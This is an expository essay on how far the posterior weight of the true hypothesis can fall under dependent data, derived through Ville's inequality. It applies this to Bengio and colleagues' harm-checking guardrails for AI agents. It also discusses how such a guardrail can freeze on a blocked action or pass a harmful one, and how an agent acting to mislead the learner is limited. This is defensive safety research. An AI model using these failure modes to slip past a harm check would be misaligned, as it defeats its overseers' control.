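# Bounding harm from dependent data through the posterior weight of the true hypothesis

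## Bayesian learning when the data are not independent

In Bayesian learning, the learner starts with a set of rival explanations, gives each a probability, and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as observations arrive. Statisticians use this method for estimation and forecasting, and some AI safety researchers want to use it to block harmful actions by AI systems. Before a system acts, a separate check would calculate how likely the proposed action is to cause harm and reject it if that probability was too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the mathematics of such a check. The calculation is difficult because the probability of harm depends on how the world works, and several explanations may fit all the observations so far but imply different probabilities of harm for the proposed action.

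When data behave like repeated tosses of a single coin, a theorem from 1949 guarantees that more data will distinguish between the accounts. Most data do not behave like that. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, mentions weather, stock prices and driving, where a careless second can change everything afterwards. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) argues against routinely assuming independence, because the dependence between observations is often what researchers want to study. An agent has a further problem because what it observes depends on what it does.

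### Hypotheses, weights and mixtures

A hypothesis here is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations z₁, z₂, z₃, … (also called a "theory", "world model" or "environment"). It gives a probability to every possible history, and therefore to each possible next observation given the history so far. The observations need not be independent, and the rules need not stay fixed. For example, a hypothesis about the weather may make tomorrow's rain depend on today's, or on the whole past year. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) develops Bayesian prediction at this level of generality.

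The likelihood of a hypothesis h is the probability that h gives to the data that actually arrived. For a sequence, it is a product of one-step predictions, each of which takes account of everything before it:

h(z₁, …, zₜ) = h(z₁) × h(z₂ | z₁) × … × h(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Under a hypothesis called Sticky, the chance of rain is 0.5 on the first day, 0.8 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one. The record "wet, wet, dry" has likelihood 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. Under a rival hypothesis called Coin, the chance of rain is 0.5 every day, so the same record has likelihood 0.125.

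Before any data, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight w(h), and the weights sum to 1. Bayes' rule converts the prior weight into a posterior weight:

w(h | z₁, …, zₜ) = w(h) × h(z₁, …, zₜ) / m(z₁, …, zₜ)

The denominator m is the mixture, which is the average of all the hypotheses' likelihoods, weighted by their priors. If Sticky and Coin each start with a prior weight of one half, the mixture assigns the three-day record a probability of 0.1025, and Sticky's posterior weight is about 0.39. The mixture also gives forecasts, such as a chance of rain on the fourth day of 0.39 × 0.3 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.42. Because the mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, the probability it assigns to any history is at least w(h) times the probability that h assigns. Hutter calls this property dominance. Since m is the same for every hypothesis, it cancels when we divide one posterior weight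 by another, leaving the ratio of the prior weights times the ratio of the likelihoods.

The true hypothesis is the one that generates the data, and the learner does not know which one it is. The learner assigns it prior weight p₀ and, after t observations, posterior weight pₜ. Realizability is the assumption that the learner's class of hypotheses contains the true one and that p₀ is above zero.

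This is a lot to assume, and things can go badly without it. Bengio and colleagues describe a fair coin and a learner who considers only two biased ones. Say the biases are 0.6 and 0.4 towards heads, with equal prior weights. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 coin by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the logarithm of the odds goes on a random walk. With probability 1, the learner comes close to certainty in each biased coin, over and over, for ever. (The paper cites this example to show that convergence needs independent data. That looks like a slip: the tosses are independent, and what the example lacks is a positive prior weight on the truth.)

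Harm is treated as a binary event. Each hypothesis assigns it a probability, given the history, the present context and a proposed action. In the simplest case, the context is the current state of the world, and the hypothesis gives the probability of each next state after the action. A separate specification gives the probability that each next state counts as harmful. The probability of harm is then the sum, over all next states, of the product of these two probabilities. A guardrail is a check that rejects an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. Ideally, the guardrail would compare C with the probability of harm under the true hypothesis, but that probability is unknown.

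### What independent data would guarantee

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each observation comes independently from one unchanging distribution. If the data are i.i.d., the class is countable, no two hypotheses in it are the same distribution, and p₀ is positive, then pₜ tends to 1 with probability 1. Bengio and colleagues derive this from a 1949 theorem by the probabilist Joseph Doob; Miller (2018) gives a full proof of the theorem in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. Doob's theorem allows for an exceptional set of hypotheses on which the posterior may fail to concentrate, and guarantees only that this set has prior probability zero. This is a real weakness for continuous families, and Miller concedes that one cannot say whether any given point is outside this set. The problem does not arise for the true hypothesis in a countable class, because a hypothesis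 with positive prior weight cannot belong to a set of prior probability zero. After some finite number of observations, the true hypothesis permanently outweighs every other, but the learner cannot tell from the theorem when this has happened.

### Where the evidence stops accumulating

The i.i.d. result relies on evidence for the truth accumulating at a steady average rate. If the truth is a fair coin and the rival is a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, each toss adds on average about 0.02 to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the truth's weight to the rival's. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is positive whenever two distributions differ. After 500 tosses the logarithm has typically grown by about 10.2, which multiplies the odds on the truth by about 27,000. Hutter notes in his 2009 paper that the argument extends to stationary-ergodic sources, whose statistics stay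 the same over time and can be learned from one long run, "but essentially not beyond". With other kinds of data, the evidence can accumulate more slowly or stop accumulating.

It stops completely in the following case. An agent runs a machine with several levers and one red button. Every day the agent pulls some levers and reads a gauge, and the reading depends on the levers and on earlier readings. The learner has two hypotheses, Fire and Dud. Pressing the button starts a fire with probability 0.9 under Fire and 0.01 under Dud. The hypotheses agree on everything else. Dud has prior weight 0.9. Fire is true and has prior weight 0.1, so p₀ = 0.1.

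On the first day the gauge reads high, which both hypotheses gave probability 0.7. The posterior weight of Fire is (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7), which is 0.1. On the second day both hypotheses give the reading probability 0.4, so the factor cancels again and the weight is still 0.1. If nobody presses the button, the weight will still be 0.1 after a million days. The agent's policy doesn't affect the weight either, because Hutter writes the probability of an interaction as the product of a factor for the environment and a factor for the policy, and the policy factor is the same under both hypotheses.

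Enlarging the hypothesis class does not help. If we add a third hypothesis that mispredicts the gauge, with prior weight 0.5, and scale Fire and Dud down to 0.05 and 0.45, the readings soon eliminate the third hypothesis and Fire rises from 0.05 back to 0.1. The weight of the true hypothesis has doubled, but the odds of Fire to Dud, which are what matter for the button, stay at one to nine throughout.

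A single press would nearly settle which hypothesis is true. If a fire followed, the odds on Fire would be multiplied by 90 and its weight would rise to about 0.91. If none followed, its weight would fall to about 0.01. The hypotheses are therefore distinguishable in principle, but the record doesn't contain the observation that would distinguish them.

Now suppose the agent's actions must pass a guardrail that uses the mixture's estimate with C = 0.05. The estimate for a press is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, which exceeds C, so the guardrail rejects the press. This also blocks the only evidence that could change the estimate, so the estimate will be the same tomorrow. The rejection is correct in this case, but if Dud were true, the record would be identical and the guardrail would block a safe action forever.

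A laxer threshold of C = 0.1 exposes a different problem. The mixture's harm probability of 0.099 passes, so the agent presses a button that starts a fire nine times in ten. The correct hypothesis had too little weight to raise the average above the threshold. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which one. A majority vote can go wrong, but deferring to the most worried member cannot understate the danger. A guardrail that used the higher of the two hypotheses' harm probabilities would get 0.9 and reject the press.

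### Stuck beliefs elsewhere

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a general version of the red-button result for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that plans over all computable environments. They pick any computable policy, however foolish, and build a prior that puts weight one half on an environment that punishes deviation from it. This environment behaves just like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Following the policy provides no evidence to distinguish the two, so the environment's posterior weight stays constant. AIXI then keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that without enough exploration the prior's bias is "retained indefinitely". The theorem shows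 that Bayes' rule alone does not prevent this, but the priors in these proofs are adversarial constructions, so it does not show that a sensible prior would have such a drastic effect.

The same problem can arise in pricing. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study a seller who knows that one of two demand models is right and sees only whether each customer buys. An obvious policy is to charge whatever price maximises expected revenue under current beliefs. Under this policy the seller's beliefs converge, but possibly not to certainty, as *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts. If the policy reaches a price at which both models give the same chance of a sale, sales at that price don't help the seller tell the models apart, so the price stays the same. The Stanford thesis *Dynamic pricing with demand model uncertainty*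 reports that this leads to poor revenue. Restricting the seller to prices at which the models differ solves the problem, and the restriction is acceptable because a badly chosen price loses only a few sales.

In the button example, correcting the learner's beliefs through exploration means pressing the button. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows how general this difficulty is. An agent that is sure to approach optimal behaviour in every environment of a broad class must try everything infinitely often. Under a mild assumption about rewards, every conceivable event therefore eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent's own destruction is one such event, so the exploration that corrects its beliefs may also destroy it.

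### Freezing without any actions

Actions are the most natural cause of stuck beliefs, but beliefs can also get stuck without them. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a sequence of zeros and ones. Under the true hypothesis, the first symbol is 1 with a small probability, say 0.05. Under the rival, it is certain to be 1. Both hypotheses treat every later symbol as a fair coin flip. Suppose the prior weight of the true hypothesis, p₀, is 0.1. If the first symbol is 0, the rival is ruled out and the true hypothesis has weight 1. If the first symbol is 1, the weight of the true hypothesis drops to about 0.0055, roughly an eighteenth of its starting value, and no later symbol changes it.

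Even independent observations can produce the effect when their distributions change over time. In one of Hutter's examples, the truth is a coin with a fixed bias, and the rival is a coin whose bias oscillates around the true value and converges to it. The difference shrinks so fast that even an infinite sequence of tosses provides only a finite amount of evidence to tell them apart. Grouping similar hypotheses in advance and asking only which group contains the truth does not solve the problem, because whether two hypotheses belong together can depend on the data. Hutter illustrates this with two hypotheses that agree forever if the first symbol is 1 and differ forever if it is 0.

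Doob's theorem requires a property that *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) identifies as uniform orthogonality. Roughly, this means that the infinite sequences can be divided among the hypotheses so that each hypothesis puts all its probability on its own share. Distinct i.i.d. hypotheses have this property because they imply different long-run frequencies. Fire and Dud do not have it when nobody is at the button, because they then put the same probability on every sequence.

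The guarantees for prediction are stronger than those for identifying the true hypothesis. Hutter shows that for any countable class containing the truth, the mixture's forecasts of the entire future approach those of the true hypothesis with probability 1, even if the posterior weights never settle. In the example of the machine with the levers, the forecasts of the gauge are right from the first day. But this result covers only the future under the policy the agent follows. Leike and Hutter make the same reservation about AIXI, which learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take. A guardrail also has to judge proposed actions that it has always rejected, and accurate past forecasts give little assurance about those.

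### What remains to be guaranteed

Bengio's earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposes that an AI should refuse any action that some plausible hypothesis predicts will cause major harm. He argues that the correct hypothesis is plausible by definition, so the AI will refuse if that hypothesis predicts harm. The frozen coin shows that the plausibility of the correct hypothesis needs a proof. If "plausible" means having enough posterior weight, unlucky early data can push the correct hypothesis below the threshold and leave it there.

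Although the true hypothesis need not come to dominate the posterior when the data are dependent, Bengio and colleagues prove that its weight is unlikely ever to drop far below its initial value, p₀. This is enough to bound the probability of harm, even from an action that nobody has tried, but the bound depends on how large p₀ is.

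## Why the true hypothesis rarely loses much of its prior weight

For any failure probability δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight p₀, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the learner gives the truth a prior weight of 0.1, the chance that this weight ever falls below 0.005 is at most 5%, however long the learner watches and however strongly each observation depends on earlier ones. The proof uses an inequality from 1939 to extend a fact about a single Bayesian update to all later times.

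### What one observation does to the weight

Let Wₜ be the reciprocal of the truth's weight, 1/pₜ. It equals 1 when the learner is certain of the truth, 10 when the truth has weight 0.1 and 200 when the truth has weight 0.005, so a large W is bad news. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule changes the weight of the true hypothesis h* as follows:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ × h*(z | past) / m(z | past)

Here m(z | past) is the mixture's forecast. The truth gains weight if it gave z a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave z a lower one. Turning the equation upside down gives the rule for W:

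Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ × m(z | past) / h*(z | past)

Because the true hypothesis generates the data, z arrives with probability h*(z | past). To find the expected value of Wₜ₊₁, we multiply each possible value by this probability and add up. The factor h*(z | past) then appears once above the line and once below, and cancels:

E[Wₜ₊₁ | past] = Wₜ × Σ m(z | past), summing over every z with h*(z | past) > 0

The mixture's forecasts for all conceivable observations sum to 1, so its forecasts for the observations with positive probability under the true hypothesis sum to at most 1. The expected next value of W is therefore at most its current value, which makes W a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues prove this with integrals in place of sums, so the result also covers continuous measurements.

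In the button example from the previous section, Fire is the true hypothesis and has weight 0.1, so W = 10. If somebody presses the button, a fire starts with probability 0.9 and W falls to 1.1. If no fire starts, W rises to 90.1. The average is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 90.1, which is exactly 10.

The average stays the same if the mixture puts no probability on observations that are impossible under the truth. Otherwise it falls. Suppose the truth is a two-headed coin with prior weight 0.1 and the only rival is a fair coin. The first toss is certain to be heads, after which the truth has weight 0.18 and W has dropped from 10 to 5.5. The drop of 4.5 is 10 times the 0.45 probability that the mixture assigned to tails. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write the relation as an equality in all cases, which is not quite right when a rival gives positive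 probability to something impossible under the truth. This doesn't affect the rest of the argument, which needs only that the average does not rise.

The argument uses the reciprocal, W, because a guarantee about the weight's average does not rule out frequent large falls. Under the truth, the expected value of the weight after an observation is at least its value before. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* proves this and shows that the two are equal only when the observation is uninformative. But a weight that went from 0.1 to 1 one time in ten and to 0 the other nine times would still average 0.1. The bound on W rules this case out, because W would be infinite nine times in ten and could not average 10 or less. More generally, a large fall in the weight means a large rise in W, and if W averages at most 10, it can only have a small probability of being large.

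### From one update to all of time

Ville's inequality extends the one-step fact to all future steps. If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating W as the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. This analogy is enough to prove the inequality.

Suppose a trader buys one share at price W₀ and leaves an order to sell as soon as the price reaches some level λ above W₀. After the sale she keeps the cash.

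1. Her expected holding never grows. While she owns the share, its expected next price is at most its present price, and after the sale her cash doesn't change. At any time t, her expected holding is therefore at most W₀.
2. If the price has reached λ by time t, she holds at least λ. If it has not, she still holds something worth at least zero, because the price is never negative.
3. So λ times the probability that the price has reached λ by time t is at most her expected holding, and hence at most W₀. Dividing by λ, that probability is at most W₀/λ.
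4. This limit is the same for every t. As t grows, the probability of having reached λ by time t rises towards the probability of ever reaching it, which therefore cannot exceed W₀/λ either.

The order to sell is essential because without it the price could reach λ and fall back before time t, and the trader's holding at time t would not reflect the peak. Williams (2026) sketches the same proof in *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* by freezing the process at λ once it crosses that level.

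For the learner, W₀ = 1/p₀, so choosing λ = 1/(δ × p₀) makes the ratio W₀/λ equal to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, W therefore never goes above 1/(δ × p₀), so pₜ never goes below δ × p₀. With p₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, W starts at 10, and its chance of ever reaching 200 is at most 5%.

The probability 1 − δ in this result is over histories that the true hypothesis generates. It doesn't depend on which histories the learner considers likely, so a badly chosen prior doesn't invalidate the result, though it may make p₀ small. The result also holds whichever hypothesis is true, without the exceptional set that Doob's theorem allows.

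### Ville's gamblers

Jean Ville introduced martingales into probability theory in his 1939 thesis, as *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) recounts. His martingale is the fortune of a gambler who starts with one unit of money, never goes into debt, and bets at the odds that some probability distribution implies. If the gambler becomes very rich, that is evidence against the distribution. Ville showed that the gambler's fortune tends to infinity with probability zero under the distribution. Conversely, he showed that for any event of probability zero, some betting strategy makes the gambler's fortune tend to infinity if the event occurs.

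The learner's weights fit this picture closely. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

p₀ / pₜ = m(z₁, …, zₜ) / h*(z₁, …, zₜ)

and the right-hand side is the fortune of a gambler who bets according to the mixture's forecasts at odds set by the true hypothesis. (Williams shows that a gambler who trusts one forecast while another sets the prices does best, in terms of expected growth, with contracts that pay the ratio of the two.) For the truth to fall to a twentieth of its prior weight, this gambler would have to multiply his money by twenty while betting against the true odds. He may be lucky once, but the chance of it is at most one in twenty.

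Cohen and Hutter cite the inequality as Joseph Doob's. *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (2020) explains that Doob's optional stopping theorem extends the supermartingale property from fixed times to times that depend on the data. The trader's order to sell requires this extension.

### Why a bound at one fixed time is not enough

A quicker argument works for a single date. It uses Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. The mean of W on day 1,000 is at most 10, so the chance that the truth's weight is below 0.005 on that day is at most 5%. Ville's inequality gives the same bound for all days together.

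The difference matters because a guardrail checks proposed actions on many days, and one bad day may be enough to cause a disaster. Markov's inequality, applied to each day separately, allows a different 5% of histories to go wrong every day. Consider a price that, independently each day, is 200 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 10 every day, so Markov's inequality limits its chance of reaching 200 on any given day to 5%. But it has a 40% chance of reaching 200 within ten days and is certain to get there eventually. The price is not a supermartingale, because its expected next value after a day at 0 is 10, whereas a nonnegative supermartingale that reaches 0 must stay there.

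Markov's inequality can cover 1,000 days if we allow each day a failure probability of 0.05/1,000, so that the total is at most 0.05. But the lower bound on the true hypothesis's weight would then drop from 0.005 to 0.000005, and this method would give no fixed positive bound over infinitely many days. Ville's inequality keeps the bound at 0.005 even over infinitely many days.

The bound also covers dates chosen after looking at the data. *Derivation of Kerridge's law* (Fowlie, 2021) contrasts this with p-values, the usual measure of significance in classical tests. An experimenter who keeps sampling can eventually make a p-value as small as he likes, even when the hypothesis is true. If he instead samples until the posterior weight of the true hypothesis becomes tiny, he will probably never stop.

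### The agent's policy drops out

So far the learner has only watched. Now suppose that an agent acts, and that its actions affect what the learner sees. The agent follows a policy π, which gives each action a a probability that may depend on the whole history. The world then responds with an observation o. As in the button example, the policy's factors cancel in Bayes' rule. The expected next value of W is now

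E[Wₜ₊₁ | past] = Wₜ × Σₐ π(a | past) × Σₒ m(o | past, a)

where the inner sum again runs over the observations that the truth allows. For each action, the inner sum is at most 1. The policy's probabilities only average these sums, and an average of numbers that are at most 1 is at most 1. W is therefore a supermartingale under every policy.

The bound holds even if the agent knows the learner's prior and current weights and chooses every action to mislead it. Suppose an agent wants the learner to believe that the red button is a dud. It can press the button, hope that no fire starts, and stop as soon as the record supports that belief. If Fire is true and has prior weight p₀ = 0.1, no such plan has more than a 5% chance of ever pushing the weight of Fire below 0.005. Cohen and Hutter make this explicit by taking the worst case over all policies, which gives the same bound as for a single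 policy. They need this generality because their own agent uses the posterior weights to choose its actions.

Pairing every hypothesis about the world with the same policy extends results about sequences to an acting agent. Each pair defines a distribution over whole histories of actions and observations. The weights don't change, because the shared policy cancels, so whatever holds for learners that only observe also holds for the acting agent.

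The argument requires the true hypothesis to give the correct probability of the next observation, given the history and the action. Williams makes the corresponding point about betting, where the martingale argument does not need independent data but does need prices that come from the correct conditional distribution given the past. The condition on the true hypothesis can fail when whoever chooses the actions has information that is not in the history.

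Suppose the button starts a fire only when its fuse is working, which is nine days in ten, and that a human operator can see the fuse but the learner cannot. The operator presses only when the fuse is dead. Fire, the hypothesis that a press starts a fire with probability 0.9, correctly describes what happens when somebody presses without looking, but not this record, in which presses never start fires. Each uneventful press multiplies the odds against Fire by 9.9, so they go from 9 to about 89, then 882, then 8,733. After three presses the weight of Fire is around 0.0001, and it keeps falling with every press. The theorem still holds, but for a different hypothesis, under which this operator's presses are harmless. That hypothesis would be a poor guide for an agent that wants to press the button without seeing the fuse.

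In some formulations, the true hypothesis has to be right about the agent as well as the world. In the simple setting that Bengio and colleagues describe, a hypothesis covers both the policy that collected the data and how the world works, so the policy's factors no longer cancel if rival hypotheses differ about how the agent behaves.

### How much slack the bound has

The coin from the previous section that freezes after one toss comes close to the worst case. With δ = 0.05, the bound allows at most a 5% chance that the truth's weight falls below 0.005. The coin's first symbol is 1 with probability 0.05, and the truth's weight then drops from 0.1 to 0.005/0.905, or about 0.0055, and stays there.

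Bengio and colleagues use this construction to show that their bound is "tight", meaning that the remaining gap can be made as small as one likes. For any small ε, if p₀ is small enough, there is a version of the example in which the true hypothesis's weight ends no higher than (δ + ε) × p₀ with probability at least δ. For example, when δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, a prior weight below about 0.09 is small enough.

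The gap at larger prior weights arises because the proof of Ville's inequality treats an unsold share as worth nothing. If the first symbol is 0, the learner becomes certain of the truth and W falls to 1, its lowest possible value because a weight cannot exceed 1. If the order to sell never goes through, the trader in the proof therefore still holds a share worth 1. Subtracting 1 from W corrects this and gives a slightly better bound. The result, Wₜ − 1, equals (1 − pₜ)/pₜ, the odds against the truth. It is never negative, and it is still a supermartingale because subtracting a constant from both sides of an inequality doesn't affect it.

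In the frozen coin, the odds against the truth start at 9. They rise to 180 with probability 0.05 and fall to 0 otherwise. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of reaching 180 by 9/180 = 0.05, so the example meets the bound exactly. The same construction works for any p₀ and δ, so the odds version can't be improved without assuming more about the hypotheses.

Converting the odds back into weights gives a lower bound of δp₀ / (δp₀ + 1 − p₀) instead of δp₀. With δ = 0.05, the two bounds compare as follows.

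| Prior weight of the truth | Floor from W | Floor from the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0055 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.31 |

The improvement is large only when the learner already gives the true hypothesis a high weight. In a class of thousands of hypotheses, p₀ is likely to be tiny, so the simpler floor is almost as tight.

The odds version is older than the work on cautious agents. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves that the posterior odds against a true model are a martingale and applies Ville's inequality. D. Kerridge published an equivalent bound for equally plausible hypotheses in 1963, and Fowlie extends it to unequal priors without using martingales.

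Fowlie's proof first merges all the false hypotheses into one mixture F, weighted by their priors. It then collects every record on which the odds against the truth reach a level K for the first time. On each of these records, the prior odds against the truth times the ratio of F's probability to the truth's probability is at least K. Each record's probability under the truth is therefore at most (prior odds / K) times its probability under F. Each record ends at the first crossing, so no two can occur together, and their probabilities under F add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under the truth then add up to at most the prior odds divided by K, which bounds the probability that the odds ever reach K. The bound doesn't depend on time because the sum includes records of every length.

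In most applications the real chance of a large fall is smaller than the bound. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) attributes this mainly to overshoot. Observations arrive one at a time, so a process usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it. Suppose Fire is true, the odds against it start at 9, and engineers press the red button again and again in a fireproof chamber. By the bound, the chance that these odds ever reach 180 is at most 5%. One press without a fire takes them to 89, and a second takes them to 882. The chance that the first two presses both produce no fire is 1%, and all other routes to 180 add only about 0.02 percentage points. The frozen coin's chance equals the bound because its single jump lands exactly on 180.

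*The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023) tightens Ville's inequality by capping large starting values before averaging them. This helps when the starting value is random, but W starts at the fixed number 1/p₀, so the refinement doesn't improve the bound here.

### Weights that stay low, and truths the learner left out

The bound limits how far the truth's weight can fall, but it doesn't imply that the weight will ever rise. W stays at 10 while nobody presses the red button, which is consistent with W being a supermartingale. In the frozen coin example, the average weight rises from 0.1 to 0.95 after one toss, but that average includes the one history in twenty in which the weight stays near zero.

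By another theorem of Doob's, a supermartingale that is never negative converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Cohen and Hutter use this to show that, with probability 1, the weight of the true hypothesis does not approach zero. Since W converges to a finite limit, pₜ converges to a positive one. That limit may be 1, 0.1 or 0.0055, depending on the hypotheses and on chance.

The result also gives no rate at which the learner will find the truth. Suppose the true hypothesis is a fair coin, with prior weight 0.1, and a rival hypothesis gives heads a 0.501 chance. The learner will identify the fair coin in the end, because the tosses are i.i.d. But each toss adds on average only about two millionths to the log odds in the fair coin's favor, so the two hypotheses typically take around 1.1 million tosses to draw level. If the rival gave heads a 0.9 chance, a handful of tosses would typically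 be enough, yet the floor of δ × p₀ is the same in both cases.

Finally, the result is empty if p₀ is zero. W then starts at infinity and the floor is zero. It would be natural to hope that a hypothesis close to the truth enjoys similar protection, but the proof doesn't carry over, because the cancellation works only for the hypothesis that generates the data. Consider again the learner who has two biased coins, 0.6 and 0.4 towards heads, when the real coin is fair. At equal weights the mixture gives heads probability 0.5. The expected factor by which one toss multiplies the reciprocal of the 0.6 coin's weight is

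0.5 × 0.5/0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5/0.4 ≈ 1.04

This is above 1, so the reciprocal is not a supermartingale. By symmetry, the same holds for the 0.4 coin. Neither coin's weight has a floor, even though both approximate the real coin equally well.

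## Confidence sets built from the ratio of posterior to prior

The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it doesn't know p₀ and can't use the floor of δ × p₀ directly to decide which hypotheses to keep. Statisticians instead compare each hypothesis's posterior weight with its own prior weight, which the learner does know, and discard any hypothesis that has lost too much of its prior weight. The remaining hypotheses probably include the true one at all times.

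### A set that keeps the truth

A confidence sequence is a set of hypotheses, updated after each observation, that contains the true hypothesis at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary 95% confidence interval guarantees its coverage only at one sample size fixed in advance. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) points out that covering the truth at all times is equivalent to covering it whenever the analyst stops, even if her decision to stop depends on the data.

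Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all hypotheses always contains the truth. The difficulty is to get coverage with a small set. One solution is to keep a hypothesis h after t observations only if

w(h | z₁, …, zₜ) ≥ δ × w(h)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always passes this test, because the previous section's floor on its posterior weight is δ times its prior weight. The learner applies the test to every hypothesis and doesn't need to know which one is true.

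Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove this for any family of hypotheses whose posterior can be computed, including those in which each observation depends on earlier ones. Their proof uses the ratio p₀/pₜ, which they call the prior–posterior ratio martingale. This ratio is W from the previous section, rescaled to start at 1.

In one example, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones. Someone draws balls one at a time without replacement, so the draws are dependent. Each hypothesis is a possible number of green balls. In the plotted run, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green. In a simulated telephone poll of 1,000 people with the same split, the caller could stop after 123 calls. The poll used a uniform prior, which gives each of the 1,001 possible totals a weight just under 0.001. A rule that kept only hypotheses with a weight of at least 0.001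 would have discarded all of them before the first call.

The ratio set is easily confused with a Bayesian credible set, which is a set of hypotheses whose posterior weights add up to, say, 95%. Each hypothesis that the ratio set discards has a posterior weight below δ times its prior weight. The prior weights sum to at most 1, so the discarded hypotheses together hold less than δ of the posterior weight, and the ratio set holds more than 1 − δ. But a credible set can leave out the true hypothesis. Suppose that in the button example Fire is true and has prior weight 0.04. Dud alone then makes up a 96% credible set. If nobody presses the button, the weights never change, so Dud alone remains a 96% credible set, while the ratio set contains both hypotheses.

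### A far-fetched hypothesis with a rising weight

In this example, δ = 0.05 and one of the four hypotheses has a prior weight of one in a million. After some observations, the weights are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Posterior weight | Posterior ÷ prior | In the ratio set | Above a cutoff of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | no | yes |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.25 | yes | yes |
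| C | 0.099999 | 0.079997 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| D | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | yes | no |

The ratio rule keeps D, whose weight has tripled, and would discard it only if its weight fell below 5 × 10⁻⁸. An absolute cutoff of 10⁻³ excludes D before any data arrive, even if D is true, and readmits it only if its weight grows a thousandfold. The ratio rule discards A because A has lost 96% of its prior weight, even though A's posterior weight is still more than 6,000 times D's.

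So the ratio rule protects the true hypothesis however small p₀ is, and nobody has to estimate p₀. The drawback is that it gives every other hypothesis the same protection, however far-fetched. For example, a hypothesis with a prior weight of 10⁻⁹ might agree with Dud about everything except that pressing the red button floods the building. No gauge reading counts against it, and if nobody presses the button, its ratio never falls below Dud's, so it stays in the set as long as Dud does. The same is true of any number of variants with other disasters. The ratio set can therefore be infinite, whereas at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 10⁻³ or more at once.

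### The method of mixtures

Bayes' rule turns the condition for staying in the set into one about likelihoods:

h(z₁, …, zₜ) ≥ δ × m(z₁, …, zₜ)

With δ = 0.05, a hypothesis leaves the confidence set when the mixture assigns the data more than twenty times the probability that the hypothesis assigns them. Statisticians used this form of the rule long before anyone described it in terms of priors and posteriors.

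Abraham Wald developed sequential testing at Columbia University during the Second World War. His test compares two fixed hypotheses and stops as soon as the ratio of their likelihoods leaves a chosen range. Wald worked with independent observations, but *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985* (Lai, 2009) explains that the ratio of a rival hypothesis's likelihood to that of the true one is also a martingale when observations are dependent. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces confidence sequences back at least to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins.

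When there are many rivals, comparing each hypothesis with the rival that fits the data best is unreliable, because that rival may fit best only by luck. Suppose the truth is a fair coin, and that for each of the 1,024 possible records of ten tosses there is a rival that predicts that record with certainty. Whichever record occurs, one rival will have predicted it perfectly, so its likelihood will be 1,024 times that of the fair coin. A test that rejects a hypothesis when this ratio reaches 20 would therefore always reject the truth.

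Averaging the rivals with weights chosen in advance, known as the method of mixtures, solves the problem. In the coin example, the equal-weight average of the 1,024 rivals gives every record a probability of 1/1,024, exactly as the fair coin does, so the ratio is always 1. In general, each rival's ratio to the truth is a martingale, and so is the weighted average of these ratios. In *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025) credit Robbins's *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (1970) with combining likelihood ratios and Ville's inequality to build confidence sequences. They add that Robbins used mixtures but did not discuss the link with Bayesian inference. They prove that the mixture set and the ratio set are the same.

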